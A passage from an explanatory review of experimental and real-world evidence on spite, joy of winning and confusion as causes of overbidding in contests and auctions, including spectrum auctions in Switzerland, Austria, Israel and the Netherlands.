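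In 2014, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy changed how players received the prize. Under a proportional rule, a player who accounts for 60 per cent of the spending receives 60 per cent of the prize for certain, instead of a 60 per cent chance of winning it all. Average payoffs are the same under both rules, so self-interested players who do not mind risk should spend the same, and so should spiteful ones. In practice, people spend less when they share the prize.

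Spite does not predict this, but joy of winning does, because nobody wins a shared prize outright. Learning is another possible cause. Under the proportional rule, a player who spends too much immediately sees the effect on her earnings, but in the usual contest she might overspend, win and conclude that she chose well. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the proportional payments but announcing whoever spent the most as the winner.

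### Impulsiveness

In another experiment, Sheremeta gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. He took a low score as a sign of impulsiveness, and compared impulsiveness with other explanations for overbidding, including joy of winning, competitiveness, and attitudes to risk and loss. Competitive people spent more when he looked at competitiveness alone, but the relationship was no longer significant when he considered all the explanations together. He concluded that impulsiveness might be one of the most important causes of overbidding.

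Bruner and colleagues found the same relationship in their individual contest. They used a six-question version of the test, and each additional correct answer was associated with a bid about a quarter of a token lower. A student with a perfect score would therefore bid about 1.6 tokens less than one who scored zero, a gap nearly as large as the average excess bid of 2.0 tokens. The score did not significantly predict the bids that the same students suggested to their team-mates a few minutes later. Students may think more carefully when they have to justify a bid to someone else.

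Neither spite nor joy of winning explains why people who solve puzzles correctly would spend less. Impulsiveness could, but it does not by itself explain why people would overspend, since someone who acts without thinking could just as easily spend nothing. If impulsive people lean towards overspending, they may be acting on a desire to win that more reflective people also feel but restrain. The puzzles also require skill with numbers, so some low scorers may have misjudged the odds.

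Two other results support misjudgement as an explanation. Earlier studies found that people who did better on a quiz about the rules spent less, though Bruner and colleagues did not find this. Bruner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang in which pairs who could discuss their bid spent less than individuals, and differed less from one another. Discussion could correct a mistake more easily than remove a taste for winning, though a partner might also restrain a competitive team-mate.

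### Slow learning

Masiliūnas argued in 2023 that people overspend in contests because noisy results make it hard to learn. Fonseca's figures provide an example. Suppose a player faces a rival who spends 85, the average in the last ten rounds. She earns 15 points on average if she also spends 85, and 24 if she spends 45, which is close to her best reply. The difference is worth less than a penny, and whether she gets 200 points in any given round depends on luck alone. She would have to try each amount hundreds of times to be confident that 45 was better, but she has only 30 rounds.

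If people overspend because they learn slowly, overspending should shrink with practice, and it did in both Fonseca's experiment and that of Baik and colleagues. Spite and joy of winning, if they are stable tastes, would not cause this decline. They are more useful for explaining the overspending that remains, since spending was still well above the equilibrium when Fonseca's experiment ended. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, overspending has not shrunk in some contests with several stages, such as a tug-of-war.

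If people overspend because they cannot see what their choices are worth, showing them should reduce the overspending. In 1991 Shogren and Baik gave players a table of average payoffs for every combination of bids, and spending matched the equilibrium. This result fits confusion better than spite, because a spiteful player would have used the same table to see how much she could reduce her rival's payoff.

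Such help does not always work. Fonseca's students had an on-screen calculator that gave their chance of winning for any pair of bids, and they still overspent. The calculator did not show average profit, which may be the figure people most need. But Weimann and colleagues provided a table of average payoffs, in a contest where one player moved first and small differences in effort had a large effect on the odds. Some second players still bid so much that both players could expect to lose money. Spite and a desire to win at any price explain that behaviour better than confusion about the odds does.

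### Estimating spite from spending

The table shows the spite weight, α, that would produce the average spending in each experiment above, assuming that players weigh each rival separately. Each entry is also the joy of winning, as a share of the prize, that would produce the same spending. An entry of 0.71 means either an α of 0.71 or a joy of winning worth 71 per cent of the prize.

| Experiment | Equilibrium | Average spending | α, or w as a share of the prize |
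|---|---|---|---|
| Bruner and colleagues, prize of 8 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Fonseca, rounds 1–10 | 50 | 119.5 | 1.39 |
| Fonseca, rounds 11–20 | 50 | 95.4 | 0.91 |
| Fonseca, rounds 21–30 | 50 | 85.4 | 0.71 |
| Fonseca, one player's effort more effective, rounds 21–30 | 42 | 61.7 | 0.47 |
| Baik and colleagues, budget of 90 | 40 | 46.4 | 0.16 |
| Baik and colleagues, budget of 180 | 40 | 69.5 | 0.74 |
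| Baik and colleagues, budget of 540 | 40 | 45.9 | 0.15 |
| Baik and colleagues, budget of 180 plus a payment of 360 | 40 | 46.6 | 0.17 |

These numbers describe the participants' preferences only if the chosen motive is the sole reason for overspending and nobody makes mistakes. The table gives good reason to doubt that. The three figures for equal players in Fonseca's experiment come from the same people, so taking the figures at face value would mean that these people lost half their spite in less than an hour. It would also mean that the students in Baik and colleagues' experiment were almost five times as spiteful with a budget of 180 tokens as with one of 540.

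An estimate from one contest can still help predict spending in another. Fonseca also ran a version in which each point one player spent counted for more than twice as much as a point from the other. The weight of 0.71 from his equal contests predicts that each player will spend 72. They spent 62, which is closer to that than to the 42 that self-interest predicts. A model that includes some taste for beating the rival therefore does better here than a self-interested model with no mistakes, but a model that allows for mistakes might do just as well.

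Mistakes distort the estimates of both α and w, even when an experiment varies the prize to separate them. Spending cannot be negative, so when the prize is zero every mistake raises average spending and looks like joy of winning. Someone who overestimates how much her effort improves her odds will overspend more when the prize is larger, which looks like spite.

The two contests in Bruner and colleagues' experiment give a joy of winning of 2.4 tokens and an α of 0.71. Taken literally, that α means the average student would have paid 71 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. But two research assistants read the messages in which these students explained their bids to their team-mates, and each found only one about earning more than the other side or hurting it. They picked different messages. Spiteful students may have kept quiet about their motives, but most of the 0.71 probably reflects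 something other than spite.

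## Experiments that replace the rival with a computer or measure spite separately

If people overbid because they resent a rival's profit, they should stop when the rival is a computer that earns nothing. And if some people are more spiteful than others, those who harm a stranger in a separate task should also bid more. Experimenters have tried both approaches because bids alone often fit more than one motive. For example, *The spite motive in third price auctions* (Mill, 2017) shows that spiteful bidders in these auctions bid exactly as people who expect to regret their decision would.

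### An auction in which bidders cannot hurt each other

Bartling and Netzer compared the second-price auction with their externality-robust auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Win or lose, every bidder also receives a bonus that depends only on her own bid. With two bidders and values equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the bonus for a bid of b is b(b − 1)/200. A bid of 50 earns a bonus of 12.25 points, and a bid of 100 earns 49.5.

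The bonus removes the usual reason to shade bids in a first-price auction. Suppose a bidder's value is 40 and her rival bids his value. If she bids 41 instead of 40, she pays one point more in the 40 per cent of cases where she would have won anyway, which costs her 0.4 points on average. Her bonus rises by exactly 0.4. She also wins slightly more often, but makes no profit on the extra wins. Her best choice is therefore to bid her value.

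Now suppose the rival's value is 70 and he bids truthfully. If he wins, he pays his full value and keeps only his bonus of about 24. If he loses, he still gets the bonus, so nothing she does affects his payoff. But in a second-price auction, she could cut his surplus from 30 to 15 by bidding 55. His protection depends on his bidding truthfully. If he bid 60, he would gain 10 points by winning, and she could deprive him of them by outbidding him.

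Riley and Samuelson described the same format in 1981 and called it the "Santa Claus auction", but did not consider spite. If bidders are self-interested, the format brings the seller the same average revenue as a second-price auction. It also removes the incentive a company has to bid low when it owns shares in its rival.

The seller must know how values are distributed to set the bonuses, and if high values are rare she may sometimes pay out more than she collects. Truthful bidding is also no longer a dominant strategy, because it is best only if the others bid truthfully too. In the published version (2016), Bartling and Netzer present this as a trade-off between protecting bidders from each other and giving them a strategy that is best whatever their rivals do.

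### How much overbidding fell

Bartling and Netzer recruited 272 people in Zurich, mostly students, and assigned each to one of the two auctions, against either other participants or a computer. Everyone played 24 rounds with secret values. Those who faced people met a new, randomly chosen rival each round.

The computer repeated bids that people had made in earlier sessions, and the participants knew this. Each person in the computer version of the second-price auction had the same sequence of values as someone in the human version. The two groups therefore faced the same bids, but in the computer version a participant's bids did not affect anyone else's earnings.

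The table shows how far the average bid was above or below the bidder's value.

| Auction | Human rival | Computer rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Externality-robust | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Replacing the human rival with a computer removed 3.2 of the 5.1 points of overbidding in the second-price auction, or about 63 per cent. Bartling and Netzer do not give a percentage, but they attribute "a large part" of the gap between the second-price auction and the externality-robust auction to the fact that bidders in the latter cannot affect each other's payoffs.

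The gap between the two auctions is 5.5 points with human rivals and 1.8 points with computer rivals, so spite can't explain all of it. The illusion that Kagel and Levin described, that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost, could explain the 1.8 points. It is tempting in a second-price auction, where the winner doesn't pay her own bid. In the externality-robust auction she does pay it, so she can see that bidding higher costs more. Subtracting the 1.8 points leaves about 3.7, close to the 3.2 from the direct comparison.

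Bidding mistakes lead to equal losses in the two auctions. If her rival bids truthfully, a bidder who bids 5 points above her value loses about an eighth of a point on average in either one. The size of these losses therefore cannot explain why people overbid in one auction and not in the other.

Joy of winning should raise bids in both auctions. If winning is worth an extra 5 points to a bidder and her rival bids truthfully, her best bid is 5 points above her value in either auction. Replacing the human rival with a computer did not also lower bids in the externality-robust auction, which it should have done if people enjoy beating only other people. This is the best evidence in the experiment for spite over joy of winning, though bids in the externality-robust auction varied more, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

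The amount of spite needed is small. If everyone were equally spiteful, a spite weight of about 0.07 would raise the average second-price bid by 3.2 points, and a weight of 0.09 would raise it by 3.7.

### Joy of winning and puzzle scores

After the auctions, Bartling and Netzer gave each participant 20 points to spend on beating a computer in a contest with no prize, as in Sheremeta's experiments. People spent an average of about 8 points, worth 0.80 Swiss francs. About 30 per cent spent nothing, and 7 per cent spent all 20 points.

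People who spent more in the contest tended to bid more in all four groups, but the relationship was statistically significant only in the two groups that bid against computers. In the second-price auction against a person, someone who spent all 20 points bid an estimated 4.7 points more than someone who spent none, with a wide margin of error. The contest was also against a computer, so it may have measured how much people wanted to beat a machine. It may also have measured confusion, because people who spent more did slightly worse on visual puzzles.

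The puzzle scores were a better predictor in the second-price auction against people, where each additional correct answer out of 12 was associated with about 1.7 points less overbidding. In the other three groups, the scores were not significantly related to bids. If low scorers overbid because they misunderstood the rules, they should have overbid against the computer too. Bartling and Netzer therefore suggest that low scores may indicate spite, and cite experiments in which people who did better on the same kind of test were more cooperative or generous.

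This measures spite indirectly, and the difference between the human and computer groups was only marginally significant. Changes in bidding over the rounds give their interpretation some support. Underbidding in the second-price auction became less common, as one would expect if people were correcting mistakes, but overbidding did not.

### Common-value auctions against people and computers

van den Bos, Li and colleagues (2008), in *The value of victory*, used a common-value auction. Suppose the item is worth 100 to everyone and five bidders receive estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The highest estimate will be about 113 on average, so if everyone bids their own estimate, the winner will typically overpay by 13. This is known as the winner's curse. A sensible bidder allows for it by bidding well below her estimate.

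Participants bid too much and suffered the winner's curse against other people, but not against a computer. Van den Bos and colleagues suggested that people enjoy winning only when they beat another person. This format helps in studying motives because experimenters can teach participants the profit-maximising strategy beforehand and so rule out some confusion.

This appears to be a larger social effect than the one in Zurich, since no overbidding remained against the computer, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Bartling and Netzer used their own results to argue against the explanation that bidders enjoy beating people, because that enjoyment would also have raised bids in the externality-robust auction. Their argument is convincing for private-value auctions. It doesn't rule out a different motive in common-value auctions, where a bidder may also see winning as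 proof that she judged the item better than her rivals did.

Learning may also be part of the explanation. In *Neural Correlates of Reinforcement Learning and Social Preferences in Competitive Bidding*, van den Bos, Talwar and McClure (2013) scanned people's brains while they played common-value auctions in groups of five. A model of reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked before, described their bids well. If beating a person feels rewarding, such a learner could come to overbid against people without ever deciding to pay for the pleasure of winning.

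### What else changes when the rival is a computer

A computer rival leaves a spiteful bidder with no one to hurt, but it may also change what she believes about the competing bids. Newton‐Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of reward processing during Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and Vickrey auctions*, point out that a bidder can work out her chance of winning against a random-number generator but has to guess it against a stranger. They also cite experiments in which people's heart rates rose and they sweated more when they faced human opponents. A bidder may also think people are more skilful than a computer, or less, and may feel judged by a human opponent.

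A self-interested bidder in a private-value second-price auction should bid her value whatever she expects the others to bid. Her beliefs about their bids matter much more in a common-value auction, where her best bid depends on how they use their information.

People's bids can also reveal what an item is worth. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* notes that someone who is unsure how much she wants an item may value it more after seeing others bid for it. She would then bid more against people than against a computer, even if she had no interest in beating or hurting them. This could not have happened in Zurich, because the experimenters told each participant exactly what the item was worth to her.

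Newton-Fenner and colleagues used a random-number generator to produce all the competing bids and changed only what participants believed about where the bids came from. Twenty-four participants bid for 300 household products, such as kettles and mugs, in each of two sessions at least a week apart. In one session they knew they were bidding against a random-number generator, and in the other they believed they were bidding against a person in another room.

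The average bid was £4.66 against the supposed person and £4.56 against the computer, not a significant difference. Eleven people bid more against the person, nine bid more against the computer, and the other four showed no significant difference. Being new to the task mattered more, since people bid 26p more in their first session than in their second.

This is weak evidence against a social effect. Bids could range from £0 to £12, so the effect in Zurich would be about 38p on this scale. The margin of error around the 10p difference was more than 50p in either direction. The experimenters also did not know what the products were worth to each participant, so they could compare bids between sessions but could not tell whether anyone overbid.

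About a third of a second after people saw the result, scalp electrodes recorded a stronger brain signal associated with attention for wins than for losses, but only when people thought they were facing a person. Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that a win against a person is more noticeable, partly because the price shows how much the opponent was willing to pay. People can evidently react differently to beating a person than to beating a computer without bidding much more against the person.

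### Measuring spite in another task

Spite and risk aversion can produce identical bids in a first-price auction. To separate them, Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, measured how spiteful people were and then observed their bids in a second-price all-pay auction, where the two motives have opposite effects over most of the range of values. In this format, the higher bidder wins and both bidders pay the lower bid, much like a standoff in which two animals or firms exhaust each other until one gives up.

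Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and a bidder's value is 40. In the standard equilibrium she bids 11. If she bids one point more, she pays that point whenever she loses. A risk-averse bidder particularly dislikes this because losing is already her worst outcome, so she bids less than 11. A spiteful bidder minds it less because her rival pays the extra point too when he wins. With a spite weight of two thirds, the extra point feels to her like losing a third of a point. She also gets some satisfaction from keeping the prize from him, and in equilibrium she bids 40.

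Spite lowers bids at the very top of the range of values. Standard bids reach 140 at a value of 90 and rise without limit as the value approaches 100, so the winner can pay more than the prize is worth. A spiteful bidder is happy to let her rival win at a loss, so she limits her own bid. With a spite weight of two thirds, she bids about 203 at a value of 90 and 250 at a value of 100. She therefore bids more than the standard amount until her value reaches about 96, and less above that.

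In the experiment at the University of Jena, 138 people bid in the all-pay auction and another 106 in an ordinary first-price auction. They played 15 rounds in pairs, and in each round they stated what they would bid at every value from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

In the all-pay auction, the typical participant overbid at low and middle values and underbid at the highest ones, as the spite model predicts. When Kirchkamp and Mill fitted a model of equally spiteful bidders to the data, they obtained a spite weight of 0.66. When they fitted risk aversion instead, they estimated almost none. The underbidding at the top is weaker evidence for spite than it looks, because the standard prediction at a value of 100 is an unlimited bid, so any actual bid counts as too low. Kirchkamp and Mill also compared spite only with risk aversion, although joy of winning would raise bids in this auction too.

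Their separate measures of spite help with that problem. All participants completed three tasks:

- A questionnaire with 17 statements, such as one about deliberately slowing down at a shop checkout when the next customer seems impatient.
- A version of Kimbrough and Reiss's auction, in which a losing bidder could push up the winner's price without any risk of winning.
- Six choices about how to divide points with another person, in which every departure from the most generous option hurt the other person and never helped the participant.

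Scores on these tasks were barely correlated. The correlation between the two behavioural tasks was 0.14, and their correlations with the questionnaire were 0.08 and 0.06, neither of them significant. Answers within the questionnaire were consistent, as were the choices about dividing points, so each task may measure something stable, but they do not seem to measure the same thing. Kirchkamp and Mill put the three scores on a common scale and added them up.

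In the all-pay auction, each additional point on this combined score was associated with an average bid 3.7 points higher, with a standard error of 1.7. If the scores were scaled in the usual way, someone whose spite was one standard deviation above average bid about 7 points more. More risk-averse people bid less, and that effect was about as large. Spite and risk aversion therefore predicted who bid more about equally well, but only spite can explain why people overbid on average.

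In the first-price auction, the combined score had almost no relationship with the average bid. More spiteful people also raised their bids slightly less as their values rose, the opposite of what theory predicts. Kirchkamp and Mill speculate that spite may matter more in aggressive formats. A simpler possibility is that its effect in a first-price auction is too small for such a rough measure to detect. A spite weight of 0.1 adds only about 2 points to the equilibrium first-price bid at a value of 90, compared with 15 points in the all-pay auction. A small effect could explain why the score was almost unrelated to the average bid, but not why more spiteful people raised their bids less as their values rose.

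The division task also casts doubt on the fitted weight of 0.66. In three of the six choices, participants had to give up points to harm the other person. Doing as much harm as possible meant giving up 0.43, 0.5 or 0.67 of a point for each point the other person lost, so someone with a weight of 0.66 should have given up points in at least two of these choices. Only 12 per cent of participants ever did, and 82 per cent did no harm even when they would have lost nothing by it. The average participant was probably much less spiteful than the bids imply.

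Kirchkamp and Mill also caution that they measured spite without changing it, so another trait could explain why spiteful people bid more. The results for spite hardly changed when they accounted for several other traits, including rivalry, dislike of inequality and general concern for others.

### Brain responses to losing

Newton‐Fenner and colleagues cite a 2008 brain-imaging experiment by Delgado, Schotter and others as evidence that competition increases overbidding. Seventeen people played two-person first-price auctions in a scanner against someone they had briefly met. They also played a lottery against a computer, which assigned them a bid they could not change. The odds and payoffs came from the same bidding rule in both games, and losing never cost any money.

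The experimenters measured activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards. Winning produced about the same response in both games, but losing reduced activity more in the auction than in the lottery. People whose activity fell further when they lost an auction tended to overbid more, with a correlation of about 0.49. Their response to winning did not predict how much they overbid.

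Delgado and colleagues conjectured from these scans that people overbid partly because they anticipate losing a social competition. If so, drawing attention to losing should raise bids, and they tested this in a second experiment. New participants each bid in one of three versions of a first-price auction with values from 0 to 100. Some played the ordinary version, and some received a bonus of 15 experimental dollars whenever they won. Others received 15 at the start of each round and had to give it back if they lost. The last two versions pay the same, since in both the winner ends up with an extra 15 and the loser with nothing extra.

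Bids were higher when losers had to return the money than when bidders were offered a bonus. At a value of 50, the fitted bid was about 48 in the first case and 45 in the second. After subtracting the 15, the seller's average revenue was 45.6 when losers had to return the money, 42.4 with the bonus, and 40.9 in the ordinary version.

Delgado and colleagues considered these results inconsistent with joy of winning, but theorists define joy of winning to include both the pleasure of winning and the avoidance of the pain of losing. A bid depends on how much better winning feels than losing, so a bidder who would pay 15 to avoid the pain of losing bids the same as one who would pay 15 for the pleasure of winning. Bids in a standard auction therefore can't show which feeling is stronger, though the scans may.

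Spite also fits. A bidder who strongly disliked the winner's surplus would react badly to losing and would bid more to prevent it.

Besides having a different opponent, the lottery gave players nothing to regret, whereas losers in the auction had chosen their own bids and could regret not bidding more. And the version in which losers returned money may have worked simply because people dislike giving up money, regardless of how they feel about the rival.

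Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether winning or losing matters more. *Going, going, gone* describes a finding by Adam and colleagues that people reacted more strongly to losing a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, than to winning one. In Newton-Fenner and colleagues' experiment, however, believing that the opponent was human strengthened the response to winning, not to losing. The experiments used different auctions and measured different signals, so their results need not match exactly, but none is strong enough to settle the question.

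### How much of overbidding is social

The table compares the size of the effects.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Netzer | Person instead of computer, second-price auction | 3.2 points higher |
| Bartling and Netzer | Person instead of computer, externality-robust auction | 0.5 points lower, not significant |
| van den Bos and colleagues (2008) | Person instead of computer, common-value auction | Overbidding only against people |
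| Newton-Fenner and colleagues | Supposed person instead of computer, household products | 10p higher on a £12 scale, not significant |
| Kirchkamp and Mill | One standard deviation more spite, all-pay auction | About 7 points higher |
| Kirchkamp and Mill | One standard deviation more spite, first-price auction | About 0.1 points higher, not significant |

For second-price auctions with private values, the best estimate is that roughly three fifths of overbidding depends on having a human rival. This estimate comes from a single experiment, whose participants overbid by only about 10 per cent on average. Spite probably explains most of that three fifths, because having a human rival made no difference when bidders could not affect the rival's payoff. The share that depends on a human rival could well be smaller among people who understand the rules less well, since they would still make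 mistakes against a computer.

Applying the same fraction to contests and all-pay auctions would be wrong. If spite alone explained people's behaviour, its weight would have to be about 0.07 in the Zurich auctions, 0.66 in the Jena all-pay auction and 0.71 in the last rounds of Fonseca's contests. Students in Jena are unlikely to be nine times as spiteful as students in Zurich. The much greater overbidding when losers have to pay probably comes from something other than spite, such as a desire to win or difficulty in working out what bids will cost.

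## Real auctions in which bidders raised a rival's price

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases of bidders raising a rival's price come from sales of radio spectrum to mobile-phone companies. Several companies usually win licences in these sales, so a company can get the licences it wants and still make the other winners pay more.

### How a bid that cannot win raises a price

Suppose a government sells two identical licences, and companies A and B each value one licence at 10 and both at 12. They bid those amounts, and the government accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. The total is 20 if each company gets one licence and 12 if one company gets both, so each company wins one.

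Many spectrum auctions extend the second-price rule to sales of several licences by charging each winner what the other bidders would have paid for the licences it won. Suppose A and B each win one of two licences, and B had bid 10 for one licence and 12 for both. Without A, B would have won both, so A pays the difference between B's two bids, which is 2. B also pays 2, by the same calculation from A's bids.

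Now B raises its bid for two licences from 12 to 17 and leaves its bid for one at 10. The winners stay the same because 17 is less than 20. A's price rises from 2 to 7, but B still pays 2 because its price depends only on A's bids.

B takes a risk if it doesn't know what A has bid. If A has bid only 6 for one licence and 8 for two, B's bid of 17 for the pair beats the two single bids, which total 16. B then wins both licences for 8 and earns 4. If it had bid 12 for the pair, it would have won one licence for 2 and earned 8. B needs some spite to take that risk just to hurt A, but it needs none if it can be sure that its bid of 17 will lose.

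### The combinatorial clock auction

Regulators in Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and the United Kingdom sold spectrum in 2012 and 2013 through combinatorial clock auctions. In the first phase, called the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for a block of spectrum in each frequency band, and each company names the package of blocks it would buy at those prices. If companies ask for more blocks in a band than are available, the auctioneer raises that band's price and asks again. The phase ends when no band has excess demand, but no company has won any blocks yet.

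In the final round, companies submit sealed bids for as many packages as they like, up to a limit. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner as in the example above, sometimes with an adjustment.

A company's requests in the clock phase limit its final bids. Suppose B asked for two licences until the price of each reached 7, and then asked for only one. In the final round it can bid any amount for one licence, but its bid for two can be at most 7 higher than its bid for one. The rule is meant to prevent a company that was unwilling to pay 7 for a second licence in the clock phase from claiming later that the licence is worth more.

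The same limit also protects A, which is certain to win a licence if it bids more than 7, the most B can offer for a second one. If B knows that A values a licence at 10 and will bid accordingly, B can offer the full 7 for a second licence without any risk of having to buy it. Janssen and Karamychev (2016), in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions*, conclude that the clock phase helps companies raise each other's prices because it guarantees that some bids above value cannot win.

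B has to prepare for this during the clock phase. A second licence is worth only 2 to B, so an honest B would have stopped asking for it when the price reached 2, and could then have bid no more than 12 for the pair. By asking for two until the price reaches 7, B can later bid as much as 17. Janssen and Karamychev found in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (2013) that companies can have an incentive to prolong the clock phase this way if their rivals keep asking for the same packages. In a model with two bidders, Jonathan Levin and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that the same wish to raise a rival's price could instead lead companies to ask for less than they want. Janssen and Karamychev attribute the difference to small packages, which are fairly valuable in Levin and Skrzypacz's model and nearly useless in their own.

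The effect on prices can be large. In Janssen and Karamychev's main example, three companies compete for three blocks in each of two bands, and none may bid for more than three blocks in total. Each values a package of one block from each band at 40. A second block from the first band would add 6.5, and a second block from the other band would add 10 instead. Each company wins one block from each band, but the price depends on what happens in the final round:

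- If nobody submits any further bids, each company pays 5.
- If everyone bids their true values, each pays 16.5. Without one of the companies, the other two would share its blocks and gain 6.5 and 10.
- If everyone raises the others' prices as far as the limits allow, each pays 23.

The price of 23 comes from bids for three blocks in a single band, a package worth nothing to any of the companies. Each company makes a profit of 17, but would have made 23.5 if they had all bid their true values. Their bids therefore reduce each company's profit by 6.5, even though none of them would give up any money to hurt a rival.

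This outcome requires that nobody bids for packages smaller than the ones they asked for at the end of the clock phase. A bid for a small package can combine with a rival's oversized bid and cause the oversized bid to win. Janssen and Karamychev suggest that this condition could explain why prices were low in the British auction of 2013 and high in the Irish and Dutch auctions of 2012. Irish and Dutch operators needed a minimum amount of spectrum to keep serving their customers, so they had little use for small packages, while British operators were bidding only for additional spectrum.

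The National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction lessons learned* (2015) suggests other reasons for the low British prices. One operator, Three, knew early on that nobody else was bidding for the spectrum reserved for it or for new entrants, and seems to have planned to pay no more than the minimum price. At least two bidders also appeared to have limited budgets.

### Unequal prices in Switzerland

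In February 2012, Switzerland auctioned all its mobile frequencies at once to its three existing operators. Aradhye and colleagues cite this auction as an example of spiteful bidding, because Sunrise paid 34 per cent more than Swisscom for an inferior bundle. The table compares it with Austria's 2013 auction. The Swiss figures come from ComCom and OFCOM's *Results of the auction of all mobile radio frequencies in Switzerland* (2012), and the Austrian figures from Austria's regulator.

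| Auction | Company | Spectrum won | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2012 | Sunrise | 160 MHz | CHF 481.7m | CHF 3.0m |
| Switzerland 2012 | Swisscom | 255 MHz | CHF 359.8m | CHF 1.4m |
| Switzerland 2012 | Orange | 160 MHz | CHF 154.7m | CHF 1.0m |
| Austria 2013 | A1 Telekom | 140 MHz | €1,029.9m | €7.4m |
| Austria 2013 | T-Mobile | 90 MHz | €654.5m | €7.3m |
| Austria 2013 | Hutchison | 50 MHz | €330.1m | €6.6m |

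Frequencies below 1,000 MHz are especially useful because they carry further. Orange won fewer of them than Sunrise did, which explains some of the difference in what the two companies paid. But low frequencies do not explain why Sunrise paid CHF 122 million more in total than Swisscom, which won the same amount below 1,000 MHz and more spectrum overall. Sunrise won more than Swisscom only in the 2,600 MHz band, where it got an extra 10 MHz of one type of frequency. The minimum price for that amount was CHF 8.3 million.

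However, this pricing rule can produce very unequal prices even when everyone bids honestly. If a second licence really is worth 7 to B and only 2 to A, A pays 7 for its licence and B pays 2 for an identical one. Swisscom, the market leader, may have had good reason to value additional spectrum highly. If so, its bids for larger packages would have raised Sunrise's price whether or not Swisscom wanted them to.

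A limited budget has a similar effect. If A can spend only 10, it cannot bid more for two licences than for one, and B gets its licence for nothing. Janssen and Karamychev point out that a company can avoid this disadvantage by bidding more than it can afford, if it expects to pay much less than its bid under the auction's pricing rule. If its rivals do the same, the company may owe more than it can pay.

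Neither company complained in its press release. Sunrise (2012) described its payment as an investment and boasted of having won more low-frequency spectrum than Orange, without mentioning Swisscom. Swisscom (2012) called its own price fair. A company has little reason to tell its customers and investors that it overpaid, so Sunrise's silence is weak evidence either way. The regulators published the prices without explaining the difference. Deliberate price-raising could explain the Swiss result, but so could unequal demand or budgets.

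### Aggressive final bids in Austria

The evidence from Austria is better because the regulator, RTR, described the bids as well as the prices. Three operators bid in the auction in September and October 2013. Serentschy (2013), in *Analyse des Verlaufs der Multiband-Auktion 2013*, reports that they would have paid €765 million in total if the auction had ended with the clock phase. After the final round they owed €2.01 billion.

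RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013) attributes the increase to bids for very large packages. The operators submitted more than 4,000 final bids, and over 65 per cent were for the largest packages the rules allowed, each covering about half of the spectrum on sale. They bid almost the maximum allowed for these packages, but at times only 60 to 70 per cent of the maximum for smaller ones. The bids for the largest packages had very little chance of winning, but without them, according to RTR, the auction would have raised about €1 billion.

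Georg Serentschy, the head of RTR's telecommunications division, attributed the price to the "consistently offensive strategy followed by the bidders". He noted that the operators had also passed up an earlier chance to limit prices. After 39 rounds of the clock phase, the authority started giving them more information about demand so they could quickly settle on a division of the spectrum. The operators kept bidding aggressively for another 33 rounds.

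Janssen and Karamychev point out that this is the pattern they predict. All three operators also paid a similar price per megahertz, as one would expect if each raised the others' prices by about as much as they raised its own.

The operators gave a different explanation. Two of them challenged the result in court, and RTR's *Multiband Auction 2013* (2014) summarizes the criticisms. Each company could buy half of the spectrum, so two companies could have taken all of it and left the third with nothing. Critics argued that operators had to bid excessively to protect themselves, or try to exclude a rival first, and that one operator had only narrowly escaped exclusion. The Administrative Court upheld the result in December 2014.

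RTR replied that each operator could have guaranteed itself a package by bidding enough for the one it had asked for at the end of the clock phase. From round 58 on, all three had reduced their demands enough to leave room for everyone. RTR was defending its own auction, but its argument is sound as far as it goes. A company that fears exclusion has a good reason to bid high for the package it hopes to win, and such a bid does not by itself raise anyone else's price. The bids that did raise prices were for half of the spectrum. They could make it more expensive for a rival to exclude the bidder, but they could not prevent it.

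Fear might still have led some operators to make those bids, if they misunderstood how to protect themselves. They might also have hoped to exclude a rival, since two companies can charge customers more than three can. RTR says the winning bids of T-Mobile and Hutchison cannot have included the profits of a two-company market, because the packages they won left room for a third operator. But the losing bids for large packages determined the prices, and those bids could still have included such profits. An operator that wanted to exclude a rival for these profits would have been acting from greed and need not have been spiteful.

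### Accusations by rivals

In two other auctions, a bidder accused its rivals of trying to hurt it. Israel announced the results of its 5G frequency auction on 12 August 2020. According to Aradhye and colleagues, the Cellcom group had to pay 30 per cent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and 80 per cent more than the Partner group, whose bundle was no better than Cellcom's. That evening Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom also went to court, arguing that the rules allowed manipulation and spiteful bidding, but lost.

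If he was right, Cellcom knew how to raise its rivals' prices and chose not to, like the students in Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment who never harmed a rival even when it was free to do so. But he also had to explain to shareholders why his company had paid the most, and blaming rivals is easier than admitting to a poor bidding strategy. The court's decision does not show that he was wrong about their motives, because a company can try to hurt a competitor while following the rules.

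In an older Dutch case, one bidder used such an accusation to press another to stop bidding. In 2000, the Netherlands offered five licences for third-generation mobile services. The five existing operators faced only one other bidder, a smaller company called Versatel. Klemperer recounts that one of the five, Telfort, sent Versatel a letter during the auction threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Telfort claimed that Versatel expected others to outbid it, and so must be trying either to raise its competitors' costs or to gain access to their networks.

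Versatel soon dropped out, which left five companies for five licences and ended the auction. The sale raised less than €3 billion, far below what the government had hoped for. Telfort may have been right about Versatel, but it would have had the same reason to send the letter to an honest competitor. This ascending auction lacked the guarantees of a combinatorial clock auction, so if the others had stopped bidding at the wrong moment, Versatel would have had to buy a licence at a price it had wanted only them to pay.

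### Search advertising and eBay

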